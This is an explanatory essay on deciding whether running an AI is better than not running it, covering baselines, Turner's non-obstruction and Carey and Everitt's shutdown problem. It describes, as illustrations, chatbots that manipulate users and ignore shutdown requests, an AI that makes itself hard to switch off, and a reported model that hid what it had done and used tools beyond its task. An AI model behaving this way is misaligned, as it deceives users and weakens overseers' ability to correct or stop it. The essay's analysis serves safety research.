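# Judging whether running an AI is better or worse than not running it

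## The comparison between a world where the AI runs and one where it does not

People call an AI system beneficial in two senses. Sometimes they mean that the world with the AI in it turns out well, and sometimes that it turns out better than it would have if nobody had run the AI. The two can easily differ, because a system can improve a situation that remains terrible or slightly worsen one that remains good. The second, comparative sense is the relevant one when deciding whether to switch a system on, whether that system is a hospital's diagnostic software or a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

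Stating the comparison precisely takes four ideas from decision theory and philosophy.

A *value function*, written V below, gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Decision theorists usually call this "utility". V can measure one patient's health, a company's profit or the good of everyone who will ever live. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but the answer may differ.

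The *expected value* of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act the same way. A bet that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected value of 5, even though 5 is not a possible payoff.

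A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) build a policy from separate decision rules, each of which takes what the agent can observe at that point and returns an action. So the value of running an AI depends on which situations come up and how people respond, as well as on the software.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. On the usual philosophical analysis, "if the AI had not run, the patient would have died" is true when the patient dies in the nearest possible world without the AI, meaning the one most like the world where it runs. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, considers whether escaping from a North Korean labour camp would benefit someone who has never been in one. The sensible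 comparison is with staying in the camp, not with the person's actual comfortable life. By the same reasoning, an AI not yet built that someone might run in 2040 should be compared with 2040 without that AI, not with the present day.

### Good, and better than otherwise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment (the problem of building advanced AIs that do what is actually good), reserved the words "beneficial" and "detrimental" for the sense that involves no comparison. His *'Beneficial'* (2016) defines the word as whatever the speaker means by "really actually good". Someone who thinks the good is what people would want with fuller knowledge and reflection uses it to mean that. Someone with no worked-out theory of ethics uses it to mean whatever they ideally ought to want. Calling an AI beneficial in this sense assumes the evaluation is correct. Yudkowsky wanted such a word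 to distinguish making an AI good from making one that fools people into thinking it is good. His *'Detrimental'* defines the opposite in the same way, as "no, really actually bad" by the speaker's own view of where the future ought to go.

*AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes the aim of the field first as building AIs "such that running them is a good idea" and then as building AIs such that running them "produces good outcomes in the real world". Only the first description depends on a baseline, meaning what would happen without the AI. Running an AI that produces good outcomes is still a bad idea if leaving it off would have led to better ones.

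The comparative sense has a long history outside AI. The standard statement for individuals, as Carlson gives it, is that an event benefits a person if and only if that person would have been worse off without it, and harms them if and only if they would have been better off without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes how some moral philosophers apply the same test to the whole world, so that an action is right if the world is better with it than it would be without it.

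Put the running of an AI in the place of the action, allow for uncertainty, and the result is the *net difference*:

$$\Delta = E[V \mid \text{the AI runs}] - E[V \mid \text{the AI does not run}]$$

An AI is *net beneficial* if Δ is positive and *net detrimental* if Δ is negative. The second term is the expected value of the baseline. This section uses the simplest baseline, in which the AI stays off from the start and everyone else acts as they would without it. Other interpretations of "does not run" can give different numbers.

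The vertical bars mean "if someone sets things up so that the AI runs", not "among the cases where the AI happens to run". If a power company switches on an AI controller only during storms, nights with the controller on will have more blackouts than nights with it off, even if the controller prevents half of the blackouts that storms would otherwise cause. Causal models such as Carey and Everitt's mark the distinction with an operator, "do", for setting a variable by intervention.

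### The same AI with two different signs

Take an AI that leads to an outcome worth 100 with probability 0.7 and to an outcome worth −50 with probability 0.3. Its expected value is

$$0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times (-50) = 70 - 15 = 55.$$

If the world without the AI is worth 40, then Δ = 55 − 40 = 15 and the AI is net beneficial. If the world without it is worth 60, then Δ = 55 − 60 = −5 and the AI is net detrimental. The AI has the same policy, the same chance of going wrong and the same consequences when it does in both cases. The world without it might be worth more because, for example, the hospital that was going to use it has hired two more specialists.

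The baseline also determines how reliable the AI has to be. If the probability of the good outcome is p, the expected value of running the AI is 150p − 50, so it breaks even against a baseline of 40 when p is 0.6, and against a baseline of 60 when p is about 0.73. An AI that succeeds 70% of the time has an expected value of 55, which is better than the first baseline but worse than the second. The success rate alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to run the system, however accurately it is measured.

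The net difference is in one respect easier to determine than goodness, because it doesn't depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set. That zero is a convention, as it is on the Celsius scale. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, a person's utility function is unique only after a unit and a zero are chosen. Subtracting 57 from every number in the example lowers the AI's expected value from 55 to −2 and the two baselines to −17 and 3, but the differences are still 15 and −5. Multiplying everything by a positive constant changes the size of Δ but not its sign. A verdict of "good", however, requires a point above which things count as good. Carey and Everitt, for example, call a policy beneficial if expected human utility is at least zero, where zero is a level the modeller has chosen as neutral.

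Differences can also mislead when the baselines vary. If two AIs share a baseline, it cancels out and the AI with the larger Δ has the larger expected value, but if their baselines differ, ranking them by Δ can go badly wrong. Carlson gives an example in which a machine selects and tosses one of two coins. Coin 1 wins the player 2,000 dollars on heads and 1,000 on tails; coin 2 loses the player 2,000 on heads and 1,000 on tails. If the selected coin lands tails when it would otherwise have landed heads, the player ends up 1,000 dollars worse off with coin 1 and 1,000 dollars better off with coin 2. Yet nobody has reason to prefer losing 1,000 dollars to winning 1,000. Similarly, an AI that slightly improves a disastrous situation can have a larger net difference than an AI that does nothing for a comfortable one, but this is no reason to prefer the disastrous situation.

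### Bad worlds with a good AI, and the reverse

Let zero now stand for a world that is neither good nor bad on balance. Suppose a dam is about to fail above a city. The expected value is −80 without an AI warning system and −30 with one, because more people get out in time. The system is net beneficial by 50, even though the result is still a catastrophe. Someone who saw only the flooded city with the AI running might well conclude that the AI had failed.

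An AI can be net detrimental even when people still do fairly well with it. Suppose pupils at a school learn well from good teachers, and this outcome has a value of 70. The school then adopts an AI tutor that gives away answers too readily, and the value falls to 55. The tutor is net detrimental by 15, even though the pupils still get a decent education and may like it a lot.

Carlson's paper gives everyday cases with the same structure. In one, a punch breaks someone's nose, but without the punch a baseball bat would have injured them worse. In another, a guest enjoys a party, but without the invitation they would have gone to a concert and enjoyed it more. Carlson presents these as problems for the comparative account of *harm*, because many people find it plainly false that the punch benefits the victim or that the invitation harms the guest. This objection applies less to the net difference,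 because that only compares how good the two courses of events are, not who has wronged whom. For the same reason, calling an AI "net beneficial" does not praise its conduct, and a positive Δ does not excuse what the AI does along the way.

A positive Δ shows that running the AI is better than not running it, but not that running it is the best option. Classic utilitarians hold that an act is right only if it produces more good than every available alternative, and running a repaired version of the same AI may be one of those alternatives.

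A single number for V can also hide who gains and who loses. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define an AI's utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal. They keep separate measurements for each kind of user, goal and setting because "aggregation is itself a form of concealment". Suppose a coding assistant is worth 10 to a firm's senior engineers and −8 to its juniors, who stop learning to find their own mistakes. With equal weights, the total is +2. If the juniors count one and a half times as much, it is −2. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that a decision to deploy needs a total like this, but they treat the weighting as a step in reporting the result, not as part of the definition of utility.

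### Before the event and after it

Δ is a judgement made before the AI runs, based on probabilities. In the worked example, the AI is net beneficial by 15 against a baseline of 40, but it has a 30% chance of leading to −50, which is 90 worse than not running it. Even if that happens, running it was the better choice given the information available at the time.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering compares two medical procedures. One causes ten minutes of pain for certain. The other causes none with probability 0.9 and twenty minutes with probability 0.1, so two minutes in expectation. According to the essay, a doctor who picks the second procedure has chosen correctly even if the patient ends up with twenty minutes of pain. But some utilitarians hold that only actual consequences count. In an example from the *Consequentialism* article, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home,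 and the teenager dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. These utilitarians hold that Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly. The dispute matters less than it might seem for deciding whether to run an AI, since whoever decides can't yet know the actual consequences.

The choice of probabilities matters more. In the same article, a father, Bob, feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he wasn't paying attention, and his young son Don does the same because he doesn't know that rotten meat makes people sick. Neither foresees the harm, but Bob could easily have done so, whereas in Don's case only someone better informed could have. A developer who never opens the file of test results is in Bob's position, and Δ may be positive given the developer's beliefs but negative given the evidence in the file. A claim that an AI is net beneficial in expectation is therefore incomplete unless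 it is clear whose probabilities it uses.

The comparison still requires an estimate after the AI has run, because only the outcome with the AI running can be observed. A hospital that installs an AI can count the patients who died afterward, but it has to infer how many would have died without the AI from other evidence, such as deaths at similar hospitals that didn't install it.

### What the AI brings about and what it intends

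Both terms of Δ concern consequences, so an AI's intentions matter only through their effects. Much of the alignment literature instead uses a definition based on intent. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with a person H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An AI that buys apples because it believes H likes them is still aligned even if H prefers oranges. Christiano compares such an AI to a devoted human assistant, who may misunderstand an instruction, fail to notice a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but would not make them more aligned.

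So an aligned AI can be net detrimental, while an AI that trades only to enrich its owner might leave most people better off by making prices more accurate. An AI's intentions are still useful evidence about Δ because they help predict what it will do in untested situations.

Even good intentions and perfect accuracy together don't guarantee a positive sign. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study people who receive AI advice and then decide how much further information to gather before they act. They measure the quality of the final decision against a benchmark without the AI. In one of their examples a doctor decides whether to treat a patient:

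| Patient's condition | Probability | Value of treating | Value of not treating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Treatment is dangerous | 0.6 | −3 | 0 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |

Before deciding, the doctor can order tests, which cost more the more uncertainty they remove. The doctor chooses the tests that maximise the value of the decision minus the cost of the tests. Without any AI, the doctor treats about 86% of severe patients, 44% of low-risk ones and 1% of those for whom treatment is dangerous. The decisions are worth about 0.36 on average.

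With an AI that always correctly reports whether the patient is severe, the doctor treats every severe patient, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Treatment is dangerous for two in three of the others, so testing to find the low-risk ones is no longer worthwhile. The doctor stops testing and treats none of the remaining patients. The decisions are worth 0.30, so the net difference is about −0.06. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible conditions, because the advice then can't divert the doctor from one distinction to another.

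That result leaves out the effort the tests take, as Chen and colleagues do on purpose, because the person who makes the effort is often not the person who judges the decision. If the effort is included, the doctor's position improves from about 0.12 to 0.30, and the same AI is net beneficial against the same baseline.

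## Formal definitions that compare an AI switched on with one switched off

Calculating the net difference requires a single value function V, and people's actions after the AI starts are treated as part of the background. In practice, people often can't write V down, and their later choices matter a great deal because they can steer the AI, work around it or turn it off again. In 2020, the alignment researcher Alex Turner included both facts in the comparison by using a small game between a person and an AI. Carey and Everitt later turned Turner's idea into theorems about an AI with an off switch. The two versions differ in when the AI is off, and an AI can pass Carey and Everitt's comparison while failing Turner's.

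### Donuts, dogs and pancakes

In Turner's game, the person first decides whether to switch the AI on. If it stays off, the person picks one of two outcomes, donuts or dogs. If it's switched on, the AI picks, and it can also choose a third outcome, pancakes, which the person can't reach alone.

A *goal*, written P, is a function that gives each outcome a payoff. Turner leaves the payoffs open, so here are some invented ones for three people the AI might be dealing with:

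| Person | Pancakes | Donuts | Dogs | Best result with the AI off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancake lover | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Donut lover | 3 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Dog lover | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the AI's policy always leads to pancakes. Switching it on raises the pancake lover from 4 to 10, but it lowers the donut lover from 10 to 3 and the dog lover from 10 to 6. A policy that always leads to donuts leaves the first two people no worse off but lowers the dog lover to 4. One that always leads to dogs leaves the dog lover no worse off but is worse than no AI for the other two. So whichever outcome the policy always leads to, at least one person would be better off with the AI switched off.

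Turner calls an AI *non-obstructive* with respect to a set of goals S if

$$\forall P \in S:\quad V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi^{AI}) \;\ge\; V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi^{AI}).$$

The first part means "for every goal P in the set S". π^AI is the policy the AI follows. The function pol takes a goal and returns the plan a person would follow to pursue it, so pol(P) reflects how capable people really are. The subscript on V means that the payoffs are those of goal P. The left side is the payoff a person with goal P can expect after switching the AI on, and the right side is the payoff they can expect after leaving it off. Turner calls each of these expected payoffs the person's *attainable utility* for P. For the dog lover and the pancake-making AI, the left side is 6 and the right side is 10, so the condition fails.

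Turner calls the left side minus the right side the AI's impact on P. This is the net difference with P in place of V, and with a person who pursues P in both terms. Non-obstruction requires this impact to be zero or more for every goal in S. In the baseline, this AI stays off and people pursue the goal themselves, without rebooting the AI or switching on a near copy of it. Turner also limits the period, suggesting a year in one place and a month in another, and allows a very small loss so that trivial effects don't determine whether an AI meets the definition.

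A single AI policy can satisfy people who want different things, because the person's plan depends on P even though the AI's policy doesn't. If the AI makes pancakes available and then lets the person choose among all three outcomes, everyone in the table gets 10, and the AI never has to find out which of them it is helping. This also gives a rough test for manipulation. If someone asks an AI for help buying shoes and ends up with blue shoes whatever they originally wanted, the AI has obstructed most of the preferences they might have had.

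### Turner's scale, and why it needs many goals

Non-obstruction is one position on a scale that Turner defines separately for each goal. "Impact" in the names of these positions means that the AI is judged only by its results, not by what it is trying to do.

| Position for goal P | Attainable utility with the AI on |
| --- | --- |
| Maximally impact aligned | The highest that any AI policy could give |
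| Impact aligned | Higher than with the AI off |
| Non-obstructive | At least as high as with the AI off |
| Impact unaligned | Lower than with the AI off |
| Maximally impact unaligned | The lowest that any AI policy could give |

For the pancake lover, an AI that always makes pancakes is maximally aligned. One that always leads to donuts yields 4, the same as the person would get with the AI off, so it is non-obstructive but not impact aligned. One that always leads to dogs yields 2 and is maximally unaligned if the AI cannot bring about anything worse.

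The middle three positions compare the AI with its absence, but the two ends compare it with other AIs. A maximally aligned AI can therefore still be net detrimental. For example, if installing a system leaves its user 5 units worse off and even the best policy for it makes up only 3 of those, the user would be 2 units better off without it.

Turner argues that requiring the AI to be impact aligned only with people's actual goal is risky, because people don't know precisely what that goal is, and a powerful AI built for a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous for the right one. An AI that maximises the number of paperclips, for example, greatly raises attainable utility for anyone who wants paperclips and ruins it for nearly everyone else. If an AI obstructs none of the goals in a broad set, the designers only need the true goal to be somewhere in the set. They also don't need to know how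 likely each goal is, because if the change in attainable utility is zero or more for every goal, the average change is too, whatever probabilities the designers assign.

Turner also uses this to explain why people want AIs to be *corrigible*, which in Turner's usage means that people can modify the AI and that it doesn't manipulate them. Someone who can correct the AI can redirect it toward whichever goal they turn out to have. But an AI that hurts one random person a day and never resists shutdown is corrigible, and it is plainly worse than nothing. An AI that nobody can correct, meanwhile, might give people more resources and then leave them alone, which would obstruct hardly any goal.

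The set S needs limits. Every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, and most people would want an AI to obstruct the goal of torturing someone. So "non-obstructive" means little unless we know which goals are in S.

### Misclassified cases and a critique

Turner concedes that the definition gives odd results in two cases. In one, a friendly AI counts as obstructive because switching it on sets off a nuclear bomb through a chain of accidents. In the other, an AI that kills everyone counts as non-obstructive because a second, unfriendly AI would soon have killed everyone if the first had been left off. Turner attributes both results to judging the AI by its impact rather than its intent.

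The accident looks like a problem of hindsight. If the expected values are based on what the user believes beforehand, as in Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, an unforeseeable explosion doesn't count against the AI. The doomed world is harder to dismiss, because almost any AI looks acceptable when the baseline is bad enough. The time limit helps, since a month in which everyone is alive is better than a month in which the AI kills them, so the lethal AI counts as obstructive over that period. But a one-month comparison ignores everything an AI does afterwards, which is probably most of what matters for a very capable AI.

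In a published critique of the definition, the critic argues that people will not stay weak for long with this AI off. They are likely to gain other powerful tools, and they may aim these at a goal that is too narrow. The critic's example is a world optimised by mistake for someone who loves 1980s hairstyles. Attainable utility without the AI is then extremely high for that goal and low for similar ones. A non-obstructive AI must not reduce attainable utility below its AI-off level for any goal in S, so it has to preserve the result of the mistake, perhaps by taking irreversible steps that people will later regret.

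The critic also gives a less exotic example, in which people can't yet tell whether their goal is P or Q, and their current plan is excellent for Q but only 40% as good for P. The AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. They would surely want to hear about it, but telling them would lower their attainable utility for Q, which the definition forbids.

The general complaint is that an AI passes the test if it helps with one goal by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, but fails if it sets one goal back by 1 and helps with every other goal by 10. With eleven equally likely goals, the average net difference is about 0.09 for the first AI and (10 × 10 − 1)/11 = 9 for the second, so anyone unsure of their goal should want the second.

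Turner disputed that attainable utility without the AI would be so uneven. Each number in the baseline is what people could get if they tried their hardest for a particular goal, so one mistaken default outcome doesn't determine all of them. But Turner agreed that the definition preserves whatever peaks there are, and that an AI can and should do better. Turner mainly replied that non-obstruction is a way of understanding why corrigibility is attractive, not a rule for an AI to follow when choosing actions.

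The two also agreed to fix the definition by requiring the AI to preserve only, say, 98% of what people could attain without it. The plan that is 99% as good for Q then passes. The critic still worried about the function pol, because if the definition assumes that people pursue their goals competently, an AI could satisfy it while leaving them in a position where they do well if they make no mistakes and terribly if they make one. Turner thought that real people are competent enough for the concept to be useful.

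Turner's reply seems right for Turner's purpose. But the critique is still valid for someone deciding whether to run a system, because an AI can be obstructive and still be well worth running.

### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt begin with a single utility function and a single request. Their *shutdown problem* has five steps:

1. The AI makes a first decision, D₁, which may influence the human.
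2. The human makes a request, H. H = 0 is a request to shut down.
3. The AI makes a second decision, D₂, typically whether to comply.
4. S records whether the AI has actually shut down, including any other agents it has created. S = 0 means that it has.
5. The human receives utility U.

The third and fourth steps are separate because an AI that launched uncontrollable copies of itself at D₁ might comply at D₂ while the copies kept running.

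The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Its user is equally likely to value the conversation or not. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. Left alone, users ask to stop exactly when they don't value the conversation. Manipulation reverses the request. Four policies then do as follows:

| Chatbot's policy | User values the conversation | User doesn't | Average |
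| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Doesn't manipulate, always continues | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulates, obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of the request | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Carey and Everitt discuss the first and last of these, and the other two follow from the same model. All but the third are *beneficial* in their sense, since they average at least zero.

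They say that a policy *weakly outperforms shutdown* if

$$E[U] \ge E[U_{S=0}].$$

The right side is the expected utility if the AI is forced to shut down after its first decision has had its effects. For the chatbot this is 0, so the two standards agree here. The inequality allows equality, and Carey (2024) keeps it that way in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. An AI that always shuts down does exactly as well as forced shutdown, so a strict inequality would fail an AI that ought to pass.

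Three conditions make up what Carey and Everitt call *shutdown instructability*.

*Obedience* means that the AI is certain to shut down if the human requests it. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Here "do" again marks an intervention, so the AI must comply even with requests that the human would not normally make.

*Vigilance* is a condition on the human that the AI's policy must ensure. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever they should expect less utility from the AI's actual policy than from shutting it down, given what they can observe. They may also request shutdown unnecessarily. The third chatbot obeys every shutdown request but still does harm, because manipulation has stopped the users who dislike the conversation from asking to end it.

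*Caution* means that E[U with S = 0] is at least zero, so people can shut the AI down without falling below the neutral level on average. Shutting down a cautious AI can still occasionally be terrible. For example, if shutdown is worth 4 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1, its expected value is 0.6, and the AI counts as cautious.

### Why the three conditions are enough

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial (Proposition 6). They do this by sorting the situations the human might face into two groups.

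In the first group, shutting down would be better than what the AI is going to do. A vigilant human requests shutdown in all of these situations, and an obedient AI complies, so the human gets exactly the value of shutdown. (Strictly, this means that the first group is empty, since a shutdown that is certain to happen can't be better than what happens.) In the second group, the AI's behaviour is at least as good as shutdown by definition. Averaging over all the situations gives

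$$E[U] \;\ge\; E[U_{S=0}] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Vigilance and obedience deliver the first inequality, and caution delivers the second. For the well-behaved chatbot, the numbers are 1/2 ≥ 0 ≥ 0.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The fourth chatbot manipulates and disobeys its users but is still worth 1/2, because it infers what they want from their reversed requests. Carey and Everitt call such a system *shutdown aligned* because it shuts down whenever shutting down is better, whether or not it is told to. They prove that caution and shutdown alignment together also make a policy beneficial.

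The difference appears when the user stops caring about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to do as it is told. Carey and Everitt calculate that the fourth chatbot is then worth −1, compared with 0 for shutdown. One way to get these numbers is to count obedience as 1 and disobedience as −1. The chatbot always disobeys, so it scores −1, while a forced shutdown happens to match the request half the time and averages 0.

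Their version of non-obstruction takes a list of possible changes, each consisting of a new utility function and a new way of making requests, and requires the AI to do at least as well as shutdown after every one of them. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. Theorem 14 states that a policy is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

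One direction of the proof reuses the argument above. A change in values doesn't affect whether the AI would obey a request, and vigilance still holds by assumption, so the AI still does at least as well as shutdown. For the other direction, Carey and Everitt show that any lapse can be made arbitrarily harmful. The second chatbot, which never stops talking, does exactly as well as shutdown in the original model. But if an unwanted conversation is worth −100 to the user instead of −1, the chatbot's average becomes (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5, while shutdown is still worth 0.

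Michael Dennis had suggested in a comment on Turner's work that corrigibility might be the only way for an AI to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt regard the theorem as partly confirming this. But the theorem relies on the list of changes being unlimited, whereas Turner's set S contains only goals that people might plausibly have. If nobody could ever mind an unwanted conversation that much, the second chatbot may obstruct no goal in S even though it ignores every request to stop.

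### An AI that people can no longer do without

Theorem 14 does not use caution, which leaves a large gap. Suppose a town puts an AI in charge of its water supply. Without the AI, the town's engineers would have carried on as before, an outcome worth 0. The AI does the job somewhat worse than they did, so running it is worth −2. Meanwhile the engineers leave and the manual controls rust, so by the time anyone considers shutting the AI down, doing so is worth −5.

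| Course of events | Value |
| --- | --- |
| The town never runs the AI | 0 |
| The AI runs and keeps running | −2 |
| The AI runs, the town comes to depend on it, then shuts it down | −5 |

A vigilant official compares −2 with −5 and correctly leaves the AI on. The AI is obedient and would shut down if asked. It outperforms shutdown by 3 and satisfies both conditions of Theorem 14. But its net difference is −2 against the baseline in which the town never starts it. The AI can bring this about without threatening anyone or resisting anything, just by making shutdown worse.

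Turner's version of the test detects the problem because "off" there means never switched on, and −2 is less than 0. Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction doesn't, because they compare against a shutdown that comes after the AI's first decision. They added a caution requirement to shutdown instructability for this reason. The water AI fails that requirement because −5 is below zero.

Caution changes what happens as well as how the AI is classified. If the town keeps its engineers in practice at no extra cost, shutting down is worth 0 rather than −5. The official now compares −2 with 0 and requests shutdown. The AI complies, and the town ends up where it would have been without the AI.

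This is a guarantee about the net difference only because the example sets zero at the value of never running the AI. A modeller could set it elsewhere. Suppose that, relative to the chosen zero, the town's old arrangements were worth 6, running the AI is worth 1, and shutting it down is worth 0.5. The AI is then cautious, beneficial and better than shutdown, but the town would have been better off by 5 without it. For "beneficial" to mean "no worse than not running it", the modeller has to set zero at the expected value of the baseline, which requires estimating that value first.

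Caution can also be too strict. Suppose a medical AI is worth 50 to its patients compared with never having used it, but −1 if the hospital shuts it down after they have come to rely on it. The AI fails the condition, so a hospital that required caution would reject it, even though patients who stayed on it would be better off by 50. Requiring caution preserves the ability to back out, which is valuable if the estimate of 50 may be badly wrong but matters little if the estimate is solid.

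### What the definitions take for granted

Vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the human's true utility function, U. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that achieves shutdown instructability by choosing the highest-reward policy among those that satisfy the three conditions. But checking vigilance and caution directly requires knowing U, and a corrigible AI is meant to cope with mistakes about what people value. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, someone who knew U could build an AI to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions.

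Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate caution and vigilance. To promote caution, designers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects, which doesn't require precise knowledge of human values. To support vigilance, designers could have AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, or use interpretability tools to detect lies. It isn't clear how close these approximations need to be. The theorem requires vigilance with probability one, and Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short sometimes.

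The definitions also need an accurate model of how people behave. Carey and Everitt note that an AI designed to learn a person's preferences and act on them may ignore instructions if it starts from wrong assumptions. In one of their models, an AI that follows the person's request without manipulating them earns an expected utility of 2/3. It can do slightly better by manipulating the person and then decoding the distorted request. But if it is mistaken about how manipulation distorts requests, the result is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. Turner's definition also depends on a model of the person, because nobody can calculate pol(P) for a real person and a long list of goals. Turner accepts this and offers the definition only as a tool for thinking.

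Even "shutdown" is hard to define for advanced systems. Cutting the power to an AI that controls an electricity network may be dangerous, and may achieve nothing if the AI has already passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt would ideally have the AI stop influencing the world and responsibly hand back control.

The conditions also do not rule out all manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm, a vigilant human has no reason to request shutdown.

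### Work from 2026

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Nayebi builds on these results but objects that they assume an explicit human utility baseline. Nayebi's AI can act at once, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. Its objective has five parts: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and lastly doing its task. The parts are weighted so that the AI never gives up any of the first four for the sake of the task. Nayebi proves that the best policy for this objective always waits for approval and sends only true messages.

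Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. Some policies meet the conditions for corrigibility in a single round but have negative expected utility, and others violate those conditions but have positive expected utility. To show that the five-part objective does benefit people, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution and applies Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6. So the AI no longer needs the human's utility function to be corrigible, but the proof of benefit still uses that function. "Net human benefit" in Nayebi's theorem means expected task utility of at least zero. Like Carey and Everitt's "beneficial", it makes a comparison with a world without the AI only if zero is set to the utility of that world.

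Another of Nayebi's theorems allows for imperfect training. Suppose the task utility can't go below −B, and averages g when none of the safety properties fail. If they fail with probability p, expected utility is at least (1 − p)g − pB, which is zero or more as long as p is at most g/(B + g). With B = 100 and g = 5, the AI can fail up to about 4.8% of the time without expected utility becoming negative. This is more useful than a condition that must hold with probability one, although someone still has to estimate g, which again depends on what people value.

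*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) takes a more practical approach to obedience. It starts with an ordinary goal and, during training, rewards each action for what it would have contributed to that goal if the AI had rejected all updates. The AI then gains nothing by preventing an update. In simple navigation puzzles and in tests with language models that write code, the resulting systems accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and they still performed well when no update came. The water AI in the example above would also have accepted shutdown, but by then nobody had a good reason to request it.

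## What counts as not running the AI

The town with the water AI had two alternatives to running it: never starting it, or shutting it down later. Most real systems have more. Suppose a company makes software for ambulance services. Its new AI decides which ambulance goes to which call, and running it in one city leads to an outcome worth 50. Each row below gives one thing a person might mean by "without the AI" and an invented value for it.

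| Baseline | What happens | Value | Net difference of running the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never built | The engineers spend the year improving the city's radio network | 52 | −2 |
| Built but never switched on | Dispatchers choose the ambulances by hand | 40 | 10 |
| Used only inside the company | Dispatchers work by hand, and the AI directs the company's own small fleet | 43 | 7 |
| Left idle | The AI runs but gives no instructions, and dispatchers lose time waiting for them | 35 | 15 |
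| Shut down now | After a year with the AI, dispatchers are out of practice and have to take over | 25 | 25 |
| Previous model kept in service | An older version of the AI chooses the ambulances | 48 | 2 |

The AI's own results are the same in every row, but its net difference ranges from −2 to 25. The −2 matters to whoever paid for the project, because they could have bought radios instead, but not to a city deciding whether to switch on the finished software, because the engineers' year has already been spent either way.

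Researchers often treat an idle AI and an absent one as the same thing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that they differ slightly, because an AI can influence its surroundings just by being there. This influence can be harmful or helpful. Idle dispatch software wastes time, but a security robot that never moves may still deter burglars.

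A complete baseline specifies both what happens to the new AI (the first five rows) and what does its job instead (the bottom row). For example, "built but never switched on" is worth 40 if the dispatchers work by hand and 48 if the older version stays in use.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In internal tests, the model followed instructions too loosely, hid the truth about what it had and hadn't done, and used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission (Gangwar, *OpenAI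 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

Nobody lost access to an AI model as a result. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the announcement. So the baseline for judging the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was people continuing to use those three models.

The choice of comparison can change whether releasing a model counts as beneficial. Suppose GPT-6 Astra is worth 60 compared with having no OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Astra would do work worth 70 but cause damage worth 15 through deception and overreach, for a total of 55. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra is then net beneficial by 55 compared with having no OpenAI models, but net detrimental by 5 compared with running GPT-6 Astra instead. A company that used the first comparison would release almost any useful model.

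If the older model, GPT-6 Astra, deceived people nearly as often as the new one, most of the damage would happen whichever model they used, and only the extra damage would count against the new model. To estimate that difference, OpenAI would need results for both models on the same tests.

An unreleased model may also be running. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company wants its development to be safe internally as well as when it ships a model to users. The issue had already come up in August with Astra, then an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and had paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. If staff will keep using a model whether or not it is released, the damage it does on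 the company's own systems is the same in both cases, so it makes sense to leave that damage out of a decision about release. But someone deciding whether staff should use the model at all needs to compare using it with not using it, and that comparison should include all of the damage.

Withholding a model may only delay its release. Gangwar notes that OpenAI could still launch GPT-6.1 Astra later. The baseline would then include some of the model's benefits, but later and perhaps with fewer faults.

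### A wire that might fail

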